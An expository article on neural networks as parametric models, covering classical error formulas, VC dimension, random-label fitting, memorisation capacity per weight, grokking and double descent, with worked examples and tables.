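# Neural networks as parametric models: what the weights do and do not explain about generalisation

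## Parametric models and how a neural network is one

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set from examples during training. After training, the network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a probability for each word that might come next. Producing good outputs for inputs that were not among the examples is called generalisation, and it is what matters in practice.

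"Parametric model" is an older term from statistics for a family of functions with a finite list of adjustable numbers. Linear regression is the standard example. Statisticians have worked out in detail how such models perform on new data, and their best-known result depends on little more than the number of parameters. A modern neural network can have billions of weights, sometimes far more than it has training examples, and still predict well. Machine learning researchers have long asked how much the parametric description explains about that success.

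### A family of functions and its index

Formally, a statistical model is a collection of probability distributions. It is parametric when a vector θ of k real numbers, with k finite and fixed, indexes the collection, so that each θ in some set Θ ⊆ ℝᵏ picks out one distribution P_θ. The normal distributions form such a family with k = 2, a mean and a standard deviation. So does the straight-line model

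y = θ₀ + θ₁x + noise,

if the size of the noise is known. Suppose x is the floor area of a flat and y its monthly rent. Then θ = (200, 15) stands for a rent of 200 plus 15 per square metre, or 800 for a flat of 40 square metres. Another θ stands for another line, and fitting the model means choosing one line from the data. With d inputs instead of one there are d + 1 coefficients.

A network fits the same template. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, write a network with L layers as

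f(x; θ) = σ_L(W_L σ_{L−1}(W_{L−1} ··· σ₁(W₁x) ··· )).

Each W is a table of weights used to compute weighted sums of its layer's inputs. Each σ is a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, that is applied to those sums before they go to the next layer. The vector θ is a single list of all the weights in these tables.

The smallest useful case has one input, two hidden units (the intermediate quantities between input and output) and one output:

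f(x; θ) = v₁·tanh(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·tanh(w₂x + b₂) + c.

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The two hidden units each have a slope w and an offset b, which makes four numbers. The output adds two multipliers, v₁ and v₂, and a constant c, so θ = (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂, v₁, v₂, c) and k = 7. With d inputs and m hidden units the count is m(d + 2) + 1, so a network with a 28 by 28 pixel image as input and 1,000 hidden units has 786,001 weights. Unlike the rent model, the network is not linear in its parameters, because the slopes and offsets are inside tanh, but a parametric model does not have to be linear.

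So far f is only a function, but the definition is about distributions. In *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari add noise to the output, y = f(x; θ) + noise, so that every setting of the weights gives a conditional distribution p(y | x, θ). A classification network needs no added noise because its last layer already outputs a probability for each label.

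### Training error and error on new data

Fitting a model requires a loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. For numerical outputs, the loss is usually the squared difference between prediction and outcome. For probabilities, it is usually the log loss, −log p(y | x, θ), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that gave probability 0.9 to the label that occurred has a loss of 0.105 nats, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats.

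Training lowers the average loss over the n training examples. The standard method, gradient descent, computes how the average loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The result is a particular vector θ̂, which gives the fitted predictor f(x; θ̂). The aim is a low expected loss on a new example from the same source, which practitioners estimate on a test set kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. When the gap is large, the model has overfitted, meaning that its weights fit chance patterns in the training sample.

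The classical reason not to always use a richer family is the trade-off between bias and variance. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and fitting the model separately to each. At any input x, the expected squared distance between the prediction and the true average response is the squared bias plus the variance. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true average response, and variance measures how much the individual predictions scatter around their average.

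Geman and colleagues use the example of a smooth curve observed at 100 points with noise of standard deviation 0.2. A rule that joins up the points has no bias at those points, but its variance there is the full variance of the noise, 0.04. A rule that ignores the data and always returns the same curve has no variance but probably a large bias. Neural networks lie between these extremes. A network with one hidden unit can represent only a small range of functions, so its bias is probably substantial. With many hidden units, the bias shrinks and the network begins to fit the noise. Geman and colleagues saw this trade-off in their experiments with artificial data, but their results with handwritten digits were more complicated.

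### What classical theory predicts

For log loss there is a formula for the cost of having to estimate parameters. Call a model well specified if some θ* in the family gives the true distribution. The excess loss is then the expected log loss of the fitted predictor minus that of θ*. If the model is also regular, a condition that rules out redundant parameters, and θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood fit, meaning the one with the lowest training log loss, then the expected excess is

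k/(2n) + terms that shrink faster than 1/n,

as Commenges (2008), in *Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood*, sets out. Nothing about the model enters except the number of its parameters.

This follows from two approximations. Near θ*, the expected loss is roughly quadratic, so the excess is about ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ I (θ̂ − θ*), where the matrix I, the Fisher information, measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Over repeated samples, θ̂ is approximately normally distributed around θ* with covariance I⁻¹/n, so it varies less in directions where the loss rises more steeply. When we average the excess over samples, the steepness and the variance cancel, and each parameter adds 1/(2n) regardless of its role in the model.

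Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, proved that the expected test loss approaches H₀ + k/(2n) and the expected training loss approaches H₀ − k/(2n), where H₀ is the loss of the true distribution. The generalisation gap is therefore k/n. They called this a universal law because it holds for any regular machine, whatever its structure.

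With k = 10 and n = 1,000, the expected excess is 10/2,000 = 0.005 nats. This means that the fitted model's probability for the outcomes that occur is, on a geometric average, about half a per cent lower than the true distribution's. On the training data, the fitted model's expected loss is 0.005 nats lower than the true distribution's, so the expected gap between training and test loss is 0.01 nats. Doubling the data would halve all these figures.

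When a model is misspecified, as most real models are, the expected excess over the true distribution becomes the misspecification risk, which is the loss that remains even for the best member of the family, plus Tr(I⁻¹J)/(2n), where J measures how much the gradient of the loss varies. In a well-specified model, I = J and the trace is k. In the early 1990s, Murata and colleagues applied this more general formula to networks, treating them as ordinary parametric models. To decide between a larger network and a smaller one contained in it, they proposed adding the predicted gap to each network's training loss and choosing the one with the lower total.

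### Why the formula does not stretch to a billion weights

For k = 10⁹ and a million labelled images, the formula gives an excess loss of 500 nats. A rule that ignores the image and assigns equal probability to each of 1,000 labels has a loss of only 6.9 nats, so 500 is too high to be useful even as a pessimistic forecast. The formula fails here because it describes the limit in which k stays fixed while n grows, and both steps of its derivation require θ̂ to be close to θ*.

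Linear regression has an exact answer, so it shows how the approximation k/(2n) becomes inaccurate. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution and noise of variance σ², *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the expected excess squared error of ordinary least squares with k coefficients as σ²k/(n − k − 1). If the noise is normal with known variance, dividing by 2σ² converts squared error to log loss, so the exact counterpart of k/(2n) is k/(2(n − k − 1)). For n = 1,000, the two compare as follows.

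| Parameters k | Classical k/(2n), nats | Exact value, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.056 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 990 | 0.495 | 55 |

The classical figure is about one per cent too low at ten parameters and half the true value at 500. As k approaches n, the exact excess grows without limit, while the classical one rises only towards 0.5. Mourtada also proved that no other distribution of inputs does much better, because σ²k/(n − k + 1) is a lower bound for all of them. Once k exceeds n, least squares no longer has a single solution, so the formula does not apply.

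The classical approximations can fail well before that. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with 4,000 observations and 800 coefficients. That is five observations per coefficient, which is enough by a common rule of thumb. In one set-up, the fitted coefficients were about 1.5 times their true size, which pushed predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. In another, the standard deviation of an estimate was about 4.75, while the classical formula gave 2.66. The variance was therefore about three times what the derivation of k/(2n) assumes for the normal distribution of the estimates.

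Sur and Candès report an earlier proof that the normal approximation holds when k²/n tends to zero. This result concerns a limit, so it doesn't set a threshold for how much data is enough, but it gives a sense of scale. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, the ratio k²/n is 0.1. A model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁹ examples to reach the same ratio.

### The five assumptions

Behind the classical result, and behind its use as a forecast of how a deployed model will do, stand five assumptions:

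1. The number of parameters k is fixed and far below the number of examples n.
2. Different parameter values give different functions. A model with this property is identifiable. The rent model loses it if floor area goes in twice, once in square metres and once in square feet, because weight can then move from one coefficient to the other without altering any prediction.
3. The data single out one best fit, so it does not matter which method finds it.
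4. New data resemble the training data. In the usual formulation both come independently from the same probability distribution.
5. The fitted rule stays fixed when it is used: θ̂ settles once and for all how each input leads to a prediction.

The second and third are easy to confuse. A straight line is an identifiable model, but infinitely many lines pass through a single data point, so the result depends on the fitting method. The fifth is obvious for linear regression but open to question for language models, where worked examples in the prompt can change how the model treats the next question without changing any weights. Correct specification is not on the list because it is the one whose failure classical theory already accounts for, in the amendment above. The later sections test the five one by one.

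### Nearest neighbours and the two senses of "parametric"

The usual contrast is nearest-neighbour prediction, which has no coefficients to fit. To predict a flat's rent, it finds the m most similar flats in the records and averages their rents. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea in writing to at least the 11th century. Its "training" consists of storing the data, so a thousand flats with one feature each require 2,000 stored numbers and a million flats require two million. The seven-weight network has seven numbers in either case. Models whose complexity grows with the amount of data are called nonparametric.

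The number of neighbours, m, controls the balance between bias and variance. If m = n, every flat gets the same prediction, the overall average. If m = 1, the method reproduces every training example exactly, including its noise, unless there are duplicates. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, states that under mild conditions even the one-neighbour rule converges to the best possible predictor. That is right if the responses have no noise. If they do, the nearest record gets closer as data accumulate, but its response still contains an error. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the variance stays near 0.04 however much data there is, while averaging over 25 neighbours would cut it to about 0.0016. Geman and colleagues therefore require m to rise slowly with n.

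A parametric model needs less data when its assumed form is right. If the true relationship is a straight line, a line fitted to a few dozen flats will predict better than a nearest-neighbour method using the same flats. But if the relationship isn't straight, more data will only bring the fitted line closer to the best straight-line approximation.

A neural network is parametric by the formal definition, because its weights are a finite vector. But this definition is weak. A single real number between 0 and 1 could in principle index any family of distributions on the real line, because there are no more such distributions than there are real numbers. The definition excludes something only if P_θ must also vary smoothly with θ. The statistical sense of the word adds the requirement that the model's complexity not grow with the data. *Nearest Neighbor Methods*, a University of Washington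 course lecture, states the test as whether the number of parameters depends on the number of samples.

By that second test, whether a network is parametric depends on how people use it. A fixed architecture has the same number of weights even when trained on ten times the data, and there are functions it cannot represent however much data it gets. But people with more data commonly build larger networks, and Geman and colleagues observed that a network whose size grows suitably with the sample can approach any regression function. They described most nonparametric estimators, networks included, as "a sequence of parametric estimators indexed by sample size", and thought the distinction somewhat artificial for a single training set. The teaching text *What are Non-Parametric models?* (Meilă, 2023) similarly lists networks with few parameters as parametric and large, deep ones as nonparametric.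 Another of its criteria is whether a parameter has meaning on its own, as the price per square metre does, unlike a single weight among millions.

Dive into Deep Learning goes further and argues that, although networks look like parametric models, it can be more reliable to think of them as nonparametric. Its main reason is that large networks, which have more weights than they need to fit the training data, tend to fit it exactly, as the one-neighbour rule does. It adds that infinitely wide networks become equivalent to a known nonparametric method. The first reason is an analogy, and it doesn't explain what the network does between the training points, where a nearest-neighbour rule uses an explicit measure of distance.

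Models other than neural networks can also have a gap between the number of parameters and the freedom a fit actually uses. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows this with polynomials. A 15th-order polynomial has 16 coefficients and will fit the noise in a small sample. Wilson added a penalty that grows with the order of the term, so that the fit uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. On three regression problems, across a range of sample sizes, the penalised polynomial matched or beat the better of a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial. It is formally a parametric model, with k = 16 at every sample size, but knowing k tells us little about how well it will predict.

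The nonparametric label has misled people too. In 1992 Geman and colleagues, treating networks as nonparametric estimators, concluded that the networks of the day were largely inadequate for hard problems of perception, and that learning complex tasks was "essentially impossible" without carefully designed biases in the architecture. Networks have since mastered image recognition and language, with architectures that do have some designed structure but also with vastly more weights. Geman and colleagues had reasoned that having many parameters to estimate leads to high variance, and so to a need for prohibitively large training sets. The formula k/(2n) relies on the same link between the number of parameters and the error on new data, so switching from one label to the other does not remove that link.

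## The number of weights as a limit on what a network can store

The formula k/(2n) predicts the error of a model whose fitted weights lie close to the best ones. Statistical learning theory assumes less, since its guarantees are meant to hold for any source of data and any way of choosing the weights. They are based on a measure of how many different labellings a family of functions can produce, rather than on the number of parameters.

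### The VC dimension

A family of functions that answer yes or no shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning yes and no to the points, some function in the family gives exactly those answers. The family's VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set it shatters.

A straight line can classify points in the plane by labelling one side yes and the other no. Three points that form a triangle have 2³ = 8 labellings, and a line exists for each. Four points always have a labelling that no line produces. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension of this classifier is therefore 3, which is also the number of coefficients in its rule, θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ > 0. However, the VC dimension doesn't always equal the number of parameters. The rule sin(θx) > 0 has one parameter and an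 infinite VC dimension, because a suitable θ makes the curve oscillate fast enough to match any labels on any number of well-chosen points.

Most modern networks use activation functions made of straight pieces, or close relatives of them. The best known is the ReLU, max(0, x). For networks with straight-piece activations, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension D attainable with W weights in L layers satisfies

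c·WL log(W/L) ≤ D ≤ C·WL log W,

where c and C are constants that do not depend on the network. The VC dimension can thus exceed the number of weights, by a factor that grows with depth.

The lower bound comes from a construction that uses weights as storage. Suppose a table has 1,000 columns and 10 rows, with an arbitrary yes or no in each cell. A single weight can store a column as the ten binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The first layer selects the weight for the requested column, and later layers extract its digits in order until they reach the requested row. The simplest version of the construction can reproduce any such table with 1,322 weights in 53 layers, so the network's VC dimension is at least 10,000.

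The guarantee about new data is a uniform convergence bound, meaning that it covers every function in the family at once. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, quote the standard result as a requirement on sample size. If n is at least C′(D + log(1/δ))/ε², for another constant C′, then with probability at least 1 − δ the training error and the error on new data differ by at most ε for every function in the family. Turned round, the generalisation gap is at most

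√( C′(D + log(1/δ)) / n ).

One example is a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 1,735,178 weights, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With L = 4 and all constants set to 1, WL log W is about 100 million, and the bound on the gap is about 45. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. Getting the bound below 1 would take about 100 million training images. Even if D were only W, the bound for 50,000 images would be 5.9.

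Better constants would not help much. If a family shatters far more than n points and a source draws its examples uniformly from those points, some member of the family fits all n training examples and gets nearly every other point wrong. A guarantee that covers every member and every source has to allow for that case.

### Networks that fit random labels

A worst-case bound could be loose because real networks never come near the worst case. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label with a random one and retrained standard image classifiers with the same settings. Random labels have no connection to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

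The networks fitted them almost perfectly. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR10 for networks trained with neither weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) nor artificially varied images. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
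| The same without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All five networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set with true labels. Fitting random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels, even though nobody had adjusted its settings for them.

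Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in principle, a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of dimension d. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then gives each input its own ReLU unit, which switches on before that input and after all the earlier ones. The output weights can then be set one at a time from left to right, each correcting the output at one input without changing those before it. For CIFAR10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, about a seventeenth of the number in the three-layer network.

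Both runs of each network used the same architecture, number of weights, number of images and training procedure. Only the labels changed, yet the small Inception's gap between training and test accuracy rose from 14 percentage points with the real labels to 90 with the random ones. Any bound computed only from the unchanged quantities must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels, so it cannot explain the 14-point gap for the real ones. This applies to bounds based on the VC dimension and to any other formula in k and n.

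It also applies to the Rademacher complexity, a refinement of the VC dimension that takes account of the actual inputs. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a family can match random labels on those inputs, which is close to what the experiment measured. For networks like these, it is near its maximum. The network with the most weights in the table also has the second-worst test accuracy, which is a further problem for counting weights.

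The experiment shows that the size of the function class does not explain generalisation in these networks. The VC theorem still holds, but its bound is above 1 here and therefore useless. The experiment also gives no reason to think that networks generalise by luck. The small Inception got 86 per cent of new images right when it was trained on real labels, so the explanation must involve the labels and which of the many fitting functions training finds. Other methods can fit noise too. The one-neighbour rule of the previous section reproduces any labels, and it often predicts well.

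Zhang and colleagues considered whether explicit regularisation, meaning restraints added to training, could explain the small gap between training and test accuracy. Weight decay and random cropping of images together raised the small Inception's test accuracy modestly, from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. Turning off all such measures on ImageNet lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points to 59.80 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. They concluded that explicit regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap.

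### Whether a smaller family would give a better bound

After 2016, many researchers tried to repair the theory by seeking uniform convergence bounds for only the functions that training reaches. These may be a small part of the function class, for instance the functions with small weights, and a bound for that part might be tight.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first tested how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained a five-layer network on increasingly large samples of n images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. The test error fell roughly as n^−0.43. Two leading bounds based on the size of the weights rose at least as fast as n^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting point when there were more examples to fit. The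 bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger, so the effect depends on the training settings.

They also prove that in certain cases no choice of a smaller family can work. The main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the label and q coordinates of pure noise, with q much larger than n. One step of gradient descent from zero sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. The coordinates that carry the label then shift every point's score by 4 towards the correct label.

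The weights contain a copy of each training point's noise coordinates, which adds about 32 to that point's score. A new point's noise has no copy in the weights, so it adds a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/q), or about 1 if q is 1,000 times n. Training points therefore score about 36 and new points about 4, and the classifier gets nearly all of both right.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training point and keep the labels, the scores become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all the reversed points wrong. The reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric.

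A uniform bound can exclude a small fraction of unlucky training sets, but it must then hold for every remaining classifier on every remaining training set. After any such exclusion, some training set and its reversal both remain. Some remaining classifier therefore has an error near 0 on new data and an error of 1 on a remaining training set. These errors differ by nearly 1, so the bound must be close to 1, which makes it uninformative. This holds even if the family contains only classifiers that training produces, all of which predict well.

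Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. Yet when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. They conjectured that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions rarely affect new data, but they make a uniform bound too loose to be useful.

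Nagarajan and Kolter state some of the argument's limits themselves. The argument applies to two-sided bounds, which restrict how far the training error can be above the true error as well as how far below. It would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, though they knew of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. The proof also does not cover training with an explicit penalty such as weight decay, which is common in practice.

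An algorithm can do well on one favourable source of data without uniform convergence. This does not contradict the textbook theorem that, for yes-or-no labels, uniform convergence is necessary for learning, because learning in that theorem means success on every source of data.

The main reply, from Negrea and colleagues, accepts the counterexample and even adds another, for linear regression with more coefficients than examples. Their defence is that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the fitted predictor with a surrogate, a closely related predictor that is easier to analyse, and split the expected gap into three parts:

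- how much worse the fitted predictor does on new data than the surrogate;
- the surrogate's own generalisation gap;
- how much worse the surrogate does on the training data than the fitted predictor.

Uniform convergence has to control only the second part. In the regression example, the surrogate is the fit that the same method would have produced from the same inputs if the outcomes had contained no noise. These surrogates form a family with a uniform bound that shrinks to zero, under conditions on the inputs already identified by others. Separate calculations account for the error from fitting the noise. The result essentially matches a known bound on the error.

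This seems a fair resolution for the cases both papers analysed. Uniform convergence can explain why the simple part of a fitted predictor generalises, but not why the rest does so little harm. Neither paper identifies the two parts for deep networks trained on real data.

### How many bits a weight holds

A network that shatters D points can store D bits, one arbitrary yes-or-no label per point. The VC dimension is thus a storage limit under ideal conditions, with the best possible weights and with points chosen to suit the network. The table-lookup construction above stores 7.6 bits per weight. A network trained in the ordinary way on ordinary inputs might store much less, and the amount can be measured.

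Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small GPT-type language models memorise. These models are transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots, and they predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Morris and colleagues trained them on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so there was no pattern to learn. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits. After training, the researchers computed how many bits it would take to encode the data using the model's predictions. The amount memorised is the number of bits saved relative to 704 per sequence.

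As the data set grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights held at most 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights, the ceiling was close to proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits each. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. Unlike the VC dimension, the number of bits stored per weight did not grow steadily with depth. At a width of 256, models with two, four and eight layers all stored between 3.5 and 3.7 bits per weight.

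Song and Ye (2026), in *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, adapted the method to much smaller transformers and obtained 0.785 bits per weight. Several differences probably contribute to the lower figure:

- **What counts as stored.** Song and Ye's models saw four random tokens and had to recall one random label, worth about 6.8 bits. Only the label counted. In the other experiment every token of the sequence was a target.
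- **Restraints on training.** Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Both make it harder to hold arbitrary details in the weights. Morris and colleagues mention neither.
- **Length of training.** Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps. Song and Ye stopped when the loss had not improved for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and after 5,000 epochs at most.
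- **Size.** Song and Ye's models for this measurement had between about 5,500 and 21,000 weights.

Neither team varied these factors separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. An earlier version of Song and Ye's paper gave 2.16 bits for the same type of transformer, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how it is measured. Both constants describe what a particular training method achieved, and a network trained with a better method might store more. For factual knowledge, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight, from models trained on invented facts.

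Even the lowest figure, 0.785 bits per weight, makes the random-label experiment less surprising. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. If the per-weight figure also holds for image networks, the small Inception's 1.6 million weights could store about 1.3 million bits, nearly eight times as much.

Large language models are at the other extreme. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 0.002 bits per training token. Such a model can memorise some passages, but it cannot have memorised most of its training data, so its performance on the rest must come from regularities that many texts share. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, memorisation grew until the capacity was full, and from then on more data improved predictions on new text. They link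 the point where capacity fills to double descent, a rise and fall in test error that the next section covers.

### When generalising is faster than memorising

Song and Ye used modular division to test whether a network with room to memorise its whole training set necessarily does so. For a prime p, the answer to a/b is the number c between 0 and p − 1 for which b·c leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. With p = 7, 3/5 is 2, because 5·2 = 10 leaves remainder 3. There are p(p − 1) questions. The network trains on half of them, and its accuracy on the other half shows whether it has learned the rule.

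Small transformers are known for grokking on such tasks, which means that they fit the training questions first and answer the held-out ones correctly only later, sometimes much later. A natural guess is that grokking begins once the network is large enough to memorise the training answers. For p = 113 there are 6,328 training answers, and storing them takes about 43,000 bits if they are treated as random. At 0.785 bits per weight, the threshold would be about 55,000 weights.

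Some networks well above this threshold still generalised without delay. With p = 107, the threshold is about 49,000 weights, but in at least one in ten runs with 137,000 weights, the network could answer the held-out questions as soon as it fitted the training questions.

Song and Ye explain the onset of grokking by comparing two times. The memorising time is the number of epochs a network needs to fit random labels with the same total number of bits, and the generalising time is the number it needs to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the held-out questions. Memorising is extremely slow when the network has little spare capacity. For random labels matching the p = 113 task in size, a network with about 114,000 weights, twice the threshold, took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs in two runs. With 146,000 weights the average was 814 epochs, and with 1.5 million it was 17. Generalising also gets faster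 with size, but less abruptly. Song and Ye's fitted formula gives a generalising time of roughly 230 epochs for the network with 114,000 weights, so it should learn the rule long before it could memorise the data. As networks grow, the memorising time falls towards the generalising time, and grokking begins near the size where the two are equal.

Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which the two times crossed almost perfectly predicted the order in which grokking set in (rank correlation 0.988), and it was a better predictor than the storage threshold alone. Grokking typically began at a size about 32 per cent below the predicted one, so the crossing indicates the trend but needs calibration to give exact values.

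The evidence has weaknesses. Song and Ye counted a size as grokking if all ten runs showed a delay of any length, and near the onset the shortest delays were only a few epochs. The generalising time and the delay come from the same accuracy curve, so some correlation between them is likely anyway. The crossing also depends on how training accuracy is measured. Song and Ye measured it during each epoch with dropout on, but memorising looked two to fourteen times faster when accuracy was measured after each epoch with dropout off. When they varied the weight decay, the crossing predicted the onset no better than the prime and the decay setting alone did. Results for different depths were too sparse to judge.

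The central observation does not depend on the full theory, however. Networks with more than enough capacity to store every training answer learned the rule without first memorising the answers. The classical assumption that k is far below n fails for such networks, and the number of weights only limits how many bits of arbitrary detail training can store in them. Below that limit, it does not determine whether the network learns a lookup table or a rule.

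## Fitting more weights than data points

The linear model f(x; θ) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ has two weights. If its only training example is the input x = (1, 2) with outcome y = 5, the weights (1, 2) fit exactly, because 1·1 + 2·2 = 5, and so do the weights (5, 0). At the new input (2, 1), the weights (1, 2) predict 4 and the weights (5, 0) predict 10. The exact fits are the weights (1, 2) + s·(2, −1) for any real number s, and they predict 4 + 3s at the new input, so any prediction there is consistent with the training example.

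This model breaks two of the classical assumptions because it has more parameters than examples and no unique best fit to the data. Its predictions depend on the rule for choosing among the exact fits. The rule that theorists have studied most selects the fit with the smallest weights.

### The minimum-norm fit

The usual measure of size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the example the squared norm is 5 + 5s², which is smallest at s = 0, so the minimum-norm fit is (1, 2).

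The general case works the same way. Let X be a table with the n training inputs as its rows and k columns, one per weight, with k larger than n and no input a combination of the others. Any weight vector splits into two parts, θ = Xᵀa + v. The part Xᵀa is a sum of the training inputs with coefficients a₁ to aₙ, and v is perpendicular to every training input, so Xv = 0. The predictions on the training data are Xθ = XXᵀa, which does not involve v. But v does add its own squared length to the squared norm, so the smallest exact fit has v = 0. Solving XXᵀa = y for a gives

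θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

This θ̂ is a weighted sum of n training inputs, so it uses at most n directions, however large k is. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) proves an equivalent result, that the minimum-norm fit makes the same predictions as a two-step method. The method first computes n new coordinates from the inputs alone, then runs ordinary least squares with n coefficients. Adding weights beyond the n-th changes the coordinates but not the number of fitted coefficients.

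Gradient descent often ends at such small fits without any instruction to do so, for reasons that a later section explains.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, varied the number of weights from far below the number of examples to far above it. Their simplest model used random Fourier features, which are waves of random direction and frequency evaluated at the input. Training sets only the weight on each wave, so the model is linear in its weights. They fitted it to 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and, where several exact fits existed, chose the one with the smallest norm.

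As the number of waves grew, the test error first fell and then rose, as the trade-off between bias and variance predicts. It peaked at 10,000 waves, where the model first fitted the training data exactly and could not classify new digits. With more waves the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many waves. Belkin and colleagues called this pattern double descent. The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model first fits its training data exactly. For networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, they found the threshold at about 40,000 weights, or one per example and class, which corresponds to only about 50 hidden units.

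The pattern was not new. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites papers from physics journals of 1989 and 1990. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) credits Vallet and colleagues, who wrote the earliest of these, with finding the pattern in minimum-norm linear regression.

A single data point is enough to show why the peak occurs. If the outcome contains an error ε, the minimum-norm fit puts an error of xε/‖x‖² into the weights. For new inputs with independent standard normal coordinates, this adds ε²/‖x‖² to the expected squared error. With one weight and a training input of 0.1, the added error is 100ε². With 100 weights and coordinates of typical size, ‖x‖² is about 100, so the added error is about 0.01ε². With n points and k weights, where k is close to n, some combination of the training inputs nearly cancels out. It has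 the same effect as the input of 0.1, because the weights must be very large to fit the noise along it. Adding weights beyond n makes such near-cancellations rarer.

The size of the effect is known exactly for inputs with independent standard normal coordinates. Below the threshold, noise of variance σ² adds σ²k/(n − k − 1), the formula from the first section. Above it, noise adds about σ²n/(k − n), a special case of a result that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, use. The fit also misses a share 1 − n/k of the true relationship, because n examples reveal only n of its k directions. For n = 1,000 and a true relationship that uses all k inputs:

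| Weights k | Error from noise, in units of σ² | Share of the true signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 900 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 10 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

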